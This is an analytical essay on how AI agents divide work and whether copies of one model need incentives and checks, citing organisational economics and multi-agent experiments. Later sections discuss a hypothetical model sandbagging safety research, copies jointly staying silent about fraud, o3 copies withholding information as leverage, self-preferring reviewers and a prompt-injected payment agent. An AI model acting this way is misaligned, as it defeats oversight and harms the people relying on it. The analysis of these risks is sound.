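A large team can share a job only if the job divides into parts that members can work on with little coordination. Modularity is the degree to which a system's parts can be built, changed or replaced with little effect on the rest. People also divide work because nobody lives long enough to learn every trade. A single trained model can hold knowledge of law, chemistry and programming, so its copies may have less reason to specialise.

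### Two watchmakers

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of modularity in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures. One thermometer per room is enough to track these long-run changes.

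Systems of this kind are also easier to build. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which takes 111 small assemblies in all. If p is the chance of an interruption as each part goes in, the average number of parts a watchmaker has to place to finish an assembly of k parts is

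[1/(1 − p)ᵏ − 1] / p.

When p is 0.01, Hora places about 1,170 parts per watch and Tempus about 2.3 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) At ten seconds a part, Hora finishes a watch in just over three hours, while Tempus takes almost nine months working around the clock.

The advantage nearly disappears if interruptions are ten times rarer, because Tempus then places only about 1.5 times as many parts per finished watch as Hora. It also disappears if unfinished work survives an interruption. A developer can save an AI agent's context and files at any point and resume later, so this reason for modularity is weaker for AI. But a saved copy of faulty work doesn't help when an agent finds an error in the foundations of a program, and the agent may have to redo everything it built on top. Building from small parts that have passed their tests limits this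 loss for both agents and people.

Another of Simon's examples shows why testing the parts matters. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. This lesson is task-based, because dividing a search into parts saves an enormous amount of work for any searcher that can check each part separately.

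### Where to draw the boundaries

A task, an organisation or a mind can be modular even if the other two are not. A task is modular if the people doing one part need to know little about the rest, and an organisation is modular if its members communicate mostly within their own units. When one cook makes soup and then a pudding, the task is modular but there is no modular organisation. Carlini's 16 agents were a modular organisation, but compiling the core of Linux was not a modular task until he found a way to divide it.

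A mind is modular if its faculties work without access to each other's information. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception works this way. For example, two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outward and the other with arrowheads pointing inward, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. He thought general reasoning was different, because anything a person knows may bear on a conclusion.

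The computer scientist David Parnas proposed dividing a task so that each module hides one decision that is likely to change, a rule he called information hiding. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two designs for a program that makes an alphabetical index. The obvious design has a module for each step, such as reading the lines, sorting them and printing the result. Every module then depends on how the computer stores the lines, so a change in storage means rewriting all of them. In Parnas's design, only one module deals with storage and the others get characters from it, so the same change affects one module.

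Parnas gave a worked example but did not measure how much time his method saves. Korson and Vaishnavi (1986) found that programmers changed a modular program much faster when the change was confined to one module, but Daly and colleagues (1994) repeated one of their experiments and did not confirm the result. Information hiding clearly reduces how much code a change affects, but its benefit to human programmers is less certain.

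Modularity also helps AI agents work within their limited contexts. Suppose a program of 100,000 lines has 100 equal modules, each with a 50-line description of how to use it. An agent working on one module can read its 1,000 lines and the other 99 descriptions, which is about 6 percent of the program. The risk, as in a hidden profile, is that a detail hidden in one module may matter to another.

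The programmer Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that a product's design copies the communication structure of the organisation that made it. Two parts fit together only if their designers have agreed on how, so the connections between parts follow how their designers communicate. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to one compiler and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

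Conway's law has better support than this anecdote. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) compared software from commercial firms with open-source products of similar size and purpose. In every pair, the more loosely connected organisation made the more modular product. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies and found that the pattern usually held within firms and industries but often failed in open collaborative projects, where people could coordinate through the shared work. Most of this evidence is correlational, and a product's structure can also shape the organisation that makes it.

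AI agents that share a code folder resemble those open projects, so the structure of their products may mirror their communication less closely. Developers can also design the product first and then start agents to match its structure. A firm would have to reorganise to do the same.

### Why people specialise

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limits how far people can specialise, since a village cannot support a full-time pin maker. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually the tighter limit. A large city, for example, has many paediatricians who do much the same work. If market size were the only limit, they would divide the field more finely.

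In their model, workers who do fewer tasks have more time to learn each one, so output per worker, B(n), rises with the number of specialists in the team, n. The cost of coordination per worker, C(n), rises too. The best size is where one more specialist adds as much to C as to B. Suppose

B(n) − C(n) = 10√n − n.

The best team then has 25 specialists. If coordination costs halve, it has 100. In the model, growth in general knowledge also raises the return to specialising, so workers' specialties become narrower as a society learns more.

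Benjamin Jones gave a related reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, and those who specialize need more collaborators. In American patent data, Jones found that each decade inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and team size rose by about 17 percent. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields. The burden of knowledge explains all three trends together, though larger teams could have other causes, such as bigger laboratories.

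Both accounts depend heavily on the fact that each person has to learn everything from the beginning in one working life.

### When all the copies know law

Suppose teaching a model law adds $10 million to its training cost. If a million instances use the model, that comes to $10 each. A human firm saves years of study by having only some employees learn law, but a firm that runs copies of this model saves nothing by leaving legal knowledge out of some of them.

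Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, built a model of the economy around this difference. In human firms, less knowledgeable workers attempt problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". If workers can solve a fraction z of problems and each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, one solver can support

1 / [h(1 − z)]

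workers. With z at 0.8 and h at 0.1, that is 50 workers. Such a firm makes good use of the solver's rare knowledge. Ide and Talamàs assume that all AI agents have the same knowledge, so none can solve a problem that has defeated another. In their model, no firm uses AI both as workers and as solvers.

The conclusion follows from the assumption, but the assumption is too strict for real systems. A copy that has read a different file or spent longer on a problem may solve what another copy could not. Developers can also run a cheap model on routine work and pass difficult cases to an expensive one. This recreates the human hierarchy, but based on computing costs rather than years of study.

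Becker and Murphy's trade-off shows why it is hard to predict how finely AI will divide its work. Copying weakens one of the main human reasons for specialising, but faster communication makes specialists easier to combine. In the example, if copying halves the gain from specialising, the best team size falls from 25 to about 6. If coordination also takes half as much effort, the best size returns to 25.

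### Ways to divide AI

Several reasons to divide work remain, including limited contexts, the speed of working in parallel, security rules about who may see what, and different models' partly independent errors. Developers have at least seven ways of doing it:

| Form of division | What differs between the parts |
|---|---|
| Separate contexts | What each instance has read |
| Role prompts | Instructions, such as to act as a lawyer |
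| Skill files | Instructions that one agent loads as it needs them |
| Different tools | What each agent can look up or do |
| Fine-tuned specialists | Weights, after extra training on one kind of task |
| Experts inside one network | Which weights process each token |
| Merged weights | Nothing after merging; the specialists have become one model |

Giving agents separate contexts has the clearest benefit. In a test by He and colleagues, three agents divided documents that were too long for any of them to read in full. One agent can use both a search engine and a calculator, so different tools do not require different agents. Dividing tools among agents is more useful when one agent should not have every permission, or when descriptions of all the tools would take up too much of its context.

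Role prompts are easy to add, but their effects are mostly small. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to act as an expert usually improved its performance or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details about the expert could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and also found only small differences overall. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less direct and harder to read. They worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. However, the answers were judged by models, which may favour professional vocabulary.

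A role prompt can divide a task usefully, even though it adds no knowledge that the model's weights lack. An agent told to look only for security flaws will do a check that might otherwise be left out.

Evidence on specialist models is mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite tests from 2023 in which general models from OpenAI beat BloombergGPT, a model trained specifically on financial data, and specialist models in medicine. But in *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models for 31 narrow tasks, which scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4 on average. These models are now old. The two results are compatible, because a specialist can be a cheap choice for one task that a firm repeats millions of times, while a broad field such as medicine draws on more of what a large general model has learned.

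Experts inside a neural network are less like human experts than their name suggests. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with eight small networks, or experts, in each layer. A router sends each token to two of them, which saves computation because the model uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for each token. The model matched or beat a 70-billion-weight model on most tests. But the router's choices depended more on grammar and layout than on subject, and it sent texts on biology and philosophy to much the same experts.

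Merging lets specialists become one generalist. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues trained eight image classifiers separately from the same starting weights, w₀. They then added up what each had learned:

w = w₀ + λ Σ (wᵢ − w₀),

where wᵢ are the weights of specialist i and λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. Models made from two specialists kept about 99 percent of the specialists' accuracy on average, and one made from all eight kept about 91 percent. The lessons interfered with each other more as their number grew. Human specialists have no equivalent of this. AI systems could divide the learning among specialists and then let one model do all the work.

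### One agent in place of a team

Most multi-agent systems use the same model in every role, so a single agent might be able to fill all of them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested this by having one agent carry out the steps of teams designed by a search program, all in a single conversation. The model was GPT-4o mini, and the six main tests covered programming, mathematics and reading.

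| Arrangement | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, step-by-step reasoning | 75.3 | not reported |
| AFlow design, run as a team | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow design, run by one agent | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow design, run as a team | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow design, run by one agent | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Dividing the task into steps raised the scores, but assigning those steps to different agents added little or nothing. The single agent was cheaper because it didn't reprocess the same text for each role, although the researchers estimated this saving instead of measuring it. With the AFlow design, the single agent did noticeably worse than the team on questions that require combining facts from several articles, scoring 68.4 against 72.1. The full record of earlier steps may have distracted it.

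Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, sets out when one agent with a set of skills can replace a team of agents. The team's steps must fit into a sequence, and all its agents must see the same history and use the same model. The replacement fails when the system depends on independent attempts, private information, opposed goals or different models. In three tests that met the conditions, one agent with a skill for each role scored within 4 percentage points of the team and used 54 percent fewer tokens. The programming test checked only whether the code had valid syntax, so it is weak evidence of the code's quality.

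Choosing the right skill is a new problem for a single agent that has many. Li gave two older models lists of invented skills. The models chose correctly over 90 percent of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20 percent with 200. Similarity between skills caused much of the error. The models made no errors with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points with ten skills and a near-duplicate of each.

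Sorting skills into groups can help, much as departments help a firm. If a model is 95 percent accurate when choosing from a list of about 14 items, it can pick one of 14 groups and then one of 14 skills within it with about 90 percent accuracy. This requires groups that are easy to tell apart. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but similar descriptions would confuse any reader.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Processing cannot add information about Y, so

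I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent could in principle write the same messages itself and then make the same decision.

The inequality limits how much information is available, not how easy it is to use. A coded letter and its key contain everything in the decoded version, but the decoded version is much easier to read. A team can therefore still help if it organises the material better than one agent does. Tran and Kiela accept a version of this point, predicting that teams will catch up when long or noisy contexts make it harder for a single agent to use the information it has. The argument also fails if some agents have information that the single agent lacks.

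Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same total budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent, a debate 38.0, and a planner with workers acting in sequence 37.6. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the debate averaged 37.0 percent and the single agent 29.0. Some teams also did better than the single agent at 500 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, two of the designs scored 66 percent on one test, compared with 60 for the single agent. Tran and Kiela point out that Gemini's controls on reasoning did not work as expected, and that teams produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit.

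Large reported gains often come from comparisons without such limits. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), the best GPT-5.4 model solved 10 percent of one set of navigation puzzles in a single attempt, while multi-agent workflows averaged 89 percent. The workflows could call the model repeatedly, so the gain doesn't show that separate agents were necessary. On two kinds of puzzle that no model solved alone, workflows solved at most 5 percent.

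Simulations can also mislead. Canhui Liu simulated 8,000 tasks and found that agents with a shared memory did better than a single expert. In his runs with commercial models, the shared-memory team scored 94 for quality and the single agent scored 92, but the team had about ten times the coordination overhead by his index. With only 12 runs per arrangement, the difference in quality could be due to chance.

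These results fit the view of Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that these groups often gain efficiency by working in parallel. The results do not show how far a group of copies of one model, given different prompts, can achieve more than its members could separately, or whether deeper specialisation will matter later.

### A society inside one model

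If one agent can play every role in a team, it is less clear where an individual ends and a group begins. The hardest case is a model whose private reasoning reads like a conversation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained to reason do better partly because they simulate an exchange between different perspectives.

They collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify conversational behaviour in each text. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than the output of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, to contain questions with answers, 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. Such behaviour was more common on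 harder problems.

To test whether it improves reasoning, the researchers examined a smaller model trained on R1's output and found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns gave accuracy only about 4 points higher than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation. So most of the gain was specific to surprise, which may simply prompt a model to check its work.

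Another experiment rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, yet questions and conflicts between perspectives became more frequent. Models that had first practised on written dialogues also learned faster than models that had practised on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training, one model scored about 38 percent if it had practised on dialogues and about 28 percent if it had practised on monologues. A version with no such practice eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so dialogue may do more to speed up learning than to raise the final score.

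The definitions don't clearly separate conversation from self-correction. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, but people say the same when they check their own sums. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested Gemini's ability to identify speakers on 1,196 debates, and it estimated the number of participants well. But those debates had between two and eight speakers, so the test does not show whether Gemini would find only one voice in one person's notes. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that questioning and checking improve reasoning than to the claim that several distinct parties take part.

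The researchers decline to say whether such reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. For lessons about groups, what the voices share matters more. They use the same weights, and each can read everything the earlier ones wrote. None has private facts to contribute, and none answers before seeing the others' answers. They meet Li's conditions for replacing a team with one agent. They also don't look nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, since any word in the text can influence any later one. On these grounds, a society of thought is one agent, and it would be a mistake to count its voices as separate judges.

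A person alone can also get a small part of a group's benefit. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people the same factual questions twice and averaged each person's two guesses. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as asking someone else, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. The delay probably helped because people had partly forgotten their first answer. A model reasoning in one context still has its first answer in that context, but a developer can at any time start a new instance that doesn't have it.

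Dialogue within one model seems to help more than the debates between copies that Choi and colleagues tested, which did no better than a vote. A likely reason is that R1's developers rewarded it for reasoning that led to correct answers, whereas the debating agents were not trained to debate. Developers could use the same kind of reward to train separate agents to question each other, and those agents could bring different evidence, which voices in a single context cannot do.

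## Shared goals: whether groups of copies still need incentives and checks

When people divide a job, each can gain by doing less than a fair share. Organisations use time sheets, bonuses and audits largely to prevent this. If every member of a group were a copy of one model with one goal, many of these measures might be unnecessary.

### Free riding and the principal-agent problem

Suppose ten partners share their firm's income equally. An extra hour of work by one partner earns the firm $100 but takes up leisure the partner values at $40. The hour's work is worth more than the leisure, but the partner would get only $10 of the $100, so a selfish partner goes home. If all ten do this, they all end up worse off. Economists call it free riding when people benefit from others' effort without contributing.

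In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that no way of dividing a firm's income gets selfish partners all to work the right amount if nobody can observe how hard each one works. Let partner i receive sᵢ(x) when the firm earns x. Each partner works the right amount only if they receive the whole of any extra dollar the firm earns, so every slope sᵢ′(x) has to be 1. With ten partners, the slopes would add up to 10, but they must add up to 1 because the partners can share out only what the firm earns. Holmström's solution was an outsider who keeps all the money if the firm misses its target, so that anyone who shirks risks losing their full share.

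Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) had proposed another remedy, a monitor who watches the others and keeps whatever is left after paying them. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs list this theory among those that economists would have to revise if AI could do most intellectual work.

A related difficulty is the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who has different aims and knows more about what is going on. (An agent in this sense is anyone who acts for someone else.)

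Holmström's proof assumes that workers find effort a burden. If they don't, even a tiny share of the income is enough to motivate them. Nobody has shown that work is a comparable burden for a language model, so free riding looks like a member-based problem. But developers can create a similar disincentive by accident. If they give each AI agent a fixed budget of tokens and score it only on its own task, every token it uses on another agent's task lowers its score.

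### From the same weights to the same goals

Bostrom expected a "copy clan" to escape the conflicts of human groups, but the clan's unity is true by definition, since the passage that AI Impacts reproduces defines it as having a common goal. Dwarkesh Patel makes a bolder claim about actual firms. He argues that if copies of one AI chief executive did every job at Google, every employee would be working only for the company's bottom line.

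This conclusion depends on three premises: copies with the same weights have the same dispositions, those dispositions give them the same goals in different jobs, and having the same goals makes them work well together.

It is mostly safe to assume that copies with the same weights have the same dispositions, if a disposition means how a model tends to respond to a given context. Copies still behave differently when their contexts or random draws differ.

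The premise about goals is much weaker, because "the same goal" can mean either that one outcome would satisfy everyone or that each party wants the same thing for itself. Two neighbours who both want a flood wall finished have the same goal in the first sense. King Francis I of France supposedly used the second sense when he said that he and Emperor Charles V were in complete agreement because they both wanted Milan, which only one of them could have.

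A model trained to get the best price for its client will oppose its own copy when one acts for the buyer and the other for the seller. The same can happen inside a company if one copy has a sales target and another has a target for avoiding customers who don't pay. The copies' identical dispositions make the conflict worse, because each pursues its target equally hard.

### Copies in social dilemmas

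Experimenters study such conflicts with the public goods game. Each of N players starts a round with e tokens and puts c of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot's total, C, by α and divides the result equally, so a player ends the round with

(e − c) + αC/N.

With seven players and α = 1.6, a token in the pot produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to the player who gave it.

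In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents running the same model play a 15-round game without being told what to aim for. Llama-3.3-70B agents gave an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 people gave in an earlier experiment. The Llama agents never free rode, which the researchers defined as giving five tokens or fewer. Agents running o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, free rode 69 percent of the time. Players could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. People in the earlier experiment mostly punished, whereas the models mostly rewarded. Running the same model did not ensure cooperation in these games, and a group of free-riding copies had no generous member to set an example.

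Newer models defect even without long reasoning. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the four, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In one-off games, the five newer models nearly always defected, and players achieved only 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. Since the instructions were selfish, this mainly shows that the models followed them well, but it also means that copies given such instructions would do badly against each other.

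The researchers then added arrangements that people use to support cooperation:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator who can play on the players' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

These remedies work by changing what each player gains from cooperating. The lesson that selfish players need them is task-based and applies to any AI agents whose goals conflict, including copies of one model.

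A copy might have one more reason to cooperate. If two identical players will almost certainly make the same choice, then probably either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or neither does and they get 1 point each. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave as if it is a good reason. Four copies of a model played a public goods game with 10 points a round, and were told they were playing with either copies of themselves or other AI agents.

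The effect depended on the model and its instructions. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that were told to put the common good first contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew they faced copies. Among copies told to act selfishly, the same knowledge raised Qwen3's contributions by about as much but lowered Llama 4's. GPT-4o showed no clear change. Telling agents that they are copies is therefore not a reliable way to make them cooperate.

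A member's position also matters. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew money from a shared pool that partly refilled each round. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its capacity, but it collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others.

### Copies told to help each other

Patel's firm would presumably tell its copies to pursue the firm's goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* comes closest to testing such an instruction. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Sharing was free, and the copies were told to maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 percent, o3-mini 50 percent and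 o3 only 17 percent.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The o3 copies reached 95 percent when a program answered every request, so they knew how to ask for information and use it. But they reached only 15 percent when a program made the requests and they had to answer. About 39 percent of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Sonnet 4's did. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output.

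The copies of o3 behaved like rival traders even though their instructions gave them a common goal. The set-up may have encouraged this, because every agent could see how much the others had earned. Hiding the earnings, the public messages and the agents' own earlier notes raised o3's output by 22 percent.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. Its copies answered 95 percent of requests in ordinary runs, but their score fell from 50 to 17 percent when a program made all the requests. They may have been overwhelmed by requests instead.

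Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 percent when a program made the requests, close to the harmony that Patel expects. The differences between these 2025 models suggest that a developer has to test whether copies of a particular model need incentives.

### Copies that get in each other's way

Hemmatian and colleagues distinguish cooperation, in which members give something up for the group's benefit, from coordination, in which they must make matching or complementary choices. Sharing a goal can remove the conflict behind failures of cooperation, but members still have to work out who should do what.

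In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. In one version, a copy could collect a target only if the other copy chose a different one. With no randomness in their answers, the copies kept choosing the same target. After each collision, both changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which copy should take which target.

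Randomness helps only partly. If each copy picks at random from the remaining targets, the chance that they finish in four steps without a collision is

(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/2) = 0.27.

No other probabilities do better if both copies use the same ones. Given ten steps and ordinary reasoning, the copies succeeded in 41 percent of games. They succeeded in 99 percent when instructed to divide the work for the whole team and then take the part that matched their label. Being alike makes it harder for copies to divide work but helps them to match each other. When both had to choose the same target, copies using ordinary reasoning succeeded in 97 percent of games.

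One message such as "I'll take the left half" would prevent most of these collisions, so the problem matters most where agents act at the same moment or can't communicate. Carlini's 16 agents shared files but still had a similar problem when they all fixed the same bug.

### Better rules or a stronger model

Groups may therefore need rules even when no member is selfish. Han compared changing the rules with using a stronger model. The rules, which Han calls institutions, determine who sees what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared record and how the final decision-maker sees it. Han also tested versions that kept a rule's procedure but removed the information it relied on, to avoid crediting the rule for a benefit that came only from adding steps.

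| What went wrong | Effect of a better rule | Effect of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Members' facts never came together | Small models beat a much larger one by 58 points | Could not supply missing facts |
| Several reports repeated one false clue | Small models beat the larger one by 68 points | Did not solve the problem |
| Old records looked current | Clear benefit for one of three models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not need the rule |
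| Simulated agents lied for private gain | Auditing 10% of reports raised accuracy from 27% to 54% | More capable agents without audits reached 40% |
| Relevant passages were hard to find | Following links between topics found more than a keyword search | A trained ranking model found more still |

The most successful rules compared each report with the evidence its author had seen. In a test with one false report, checking the report's format failed to catch it, while checking its content raised accuracy by 50 points. When a shared pool contained many faulty records, groups with a check were always right, while groups that used the same number of model calls to reason about the unchecked pool were always wrong.

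A stronger model could do without a rule when its context already contained everything it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from rules for tracking changes, finding the right expert or spotting strategic reports, because it could work these things out itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gained a little and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. Some rules will therefore become unnecessary as models improve, but models still won't be able to work out facts that nobody has passed on to them.

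The results on lying are weaker evidence about real AI agents because the liars were simulated. In the simulation, penalties had no effect when audits could not detect lies, as one would expect. When Han gave real Llama and Mistral models a chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions. The rules that helped real models dealt with missing and false information, and copies need such rules as much as strangers do.

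Better evidence also did not always lead to better answers. Answers were 6.7 points more accurate when the same passages appeared as an ordered list than as a structured record. Han also designed each puzzle around a known fault, whereas the manager of a failing team first has to find out what is wrong.

AI agents can sometimes write useful rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery proposed rules and voted on them. This raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to feed all five.

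### When the whole group has the wrong aim

Even if copies agreed perfectly with one another, they might not serve the people who own or rely on them. Patel acknowledges this in a footnote. He expects the principal-agent problem between an AI firm and its shareholders to get worse, because the AI workers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

Human employees have private aims too, but these partly cancel out. If each of 1,000 employees biases their decisions by about 10 percent, in independent directions, the average bias is only about 0.3 percent. If 1,000 copies all have a bias of 10 percent in the same direction, the average is still 10 percent, because biases in goals, like errors, don't cancel out when they are correlated.

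Suppose a model does worse work on safety research than on other research and does not disclose it. It completes 10 percent of the items in coding tasks presented as safety research, but 16 percent in matched tasks presented as research on making models more capable. In a safety team made up of a thousand copies, every copy would have the same weakness, and no dispute between them would alert anyone to it.

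Large human conspiracies often fail because somebody talks. If 50 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a model is disposed to report such frauds, there is a 90 percent chance that 50 copies of it in similar situations would all stay silent, and adding more copies would hardly change that.

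Copying also gives the people in charge an advantage. In the safety team example, about 500 independent items of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference between 10 and 16 percent. No employer could give one person that many matched tasks without the person noticing or learning from them, but a developer can give each task to a fresh copy. The developer still has to think of the right comparison.

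### Copies that check copies

Organisations often have one person check another's work. A second person may catch honest mistakes, and anyone who wants to cheat needs an accomplice. Both benefits are weaker when the worker and the checker are AI copies with the same weights.

Suppose a tenth of an author's reports contain an error, and each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the errors. One reviewer lets 2 percent of reports through with an error, and two reviewers let through 0.4 percent. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of the author, and half the errors come from something false in their shared weights, which a copy never notices. One copy lets through 6 percent and two let through 5.2 percent, and no number of copies can bring the figure below 5 percent. Review by copies helps catch random slips, but managers who treat the copies as independent reviewers will greatly overestimate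 how safe the result is.

A model may also favour its own work. Long and Teplica cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that models grading summaries were biased towards those they had written. They also cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who gave models extra training and found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text, even when people would rate the texts about equally. But Davidson and colleagues (2024) found that models could not consistently recognise their own answers and seemed to pick whichever answer they judged best. Hiding the author's name is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not correct false beliefs that the author and reviewer share.

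Separating roles still helps when something in one copy's context has misled it. Suppose an agent that pays invoices reads an email with hidden instructions to send money to a thief. A second copy that approves payments and has not read the email can refuse. But if both copies are disposed to approve a certain kind of improper payment, the second will approve it without the two conspiring. A reviewer from another model family may help, though different models also share many errors. For some decisions, a company can instead have a simple program check that the invoice matches an order and that the goods have arrived.

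## Whether human civilisation shows what many AIs together could do

No one person could design an airliner or run a national tax system, but organisations do both. Many writers infer that a large enough group of AI systems, each only as capable as a person, would be superintelligent. This is the most far-reaching conclusion about AI that people draw from human groups.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, such a system is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.

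Genewein and colleagues set a more concrete standard. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to take at most about a tenth as long. The experts have only 2010 technology, because with better technology they might build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

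### What the argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human organisations achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone.
2. They can do so because many human-level minds work together.
3. AI systems of human level could work together at least as well.
4. Developers could run far more of these systems than any organisation has employees, or run them much faster.
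5. So a group of them would far outperform any human organisation.

Premise 3 relies on AI being like people in some ways, while premise 4 relies on it being different. If 30,000 AI systems worked exactly as 30,000 people do, they would only match a large company, which is not superintelligence by either definition. But if they thought ten times as fast, they could do as much thinking in a year as the experts do in ten.

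Growth in computing supports premise 4. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion instances for each one they can run today. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to a superintelligence. But they leave open how much a group of similar language models gains from working together.

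Premise 2 is ambiguous. One person can't design an airliner partly because the work would take thousands of lifetimes, and partly, perhaps, because engineers who exchange ideas think of things none of them would have alone. If the main obstacle is time, a single AI that ran fast enough could do the work without a group. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide acknowledges that groups also bring varied knowledge and approaches, but adds that one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

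### Were past leaps in intelligence social?

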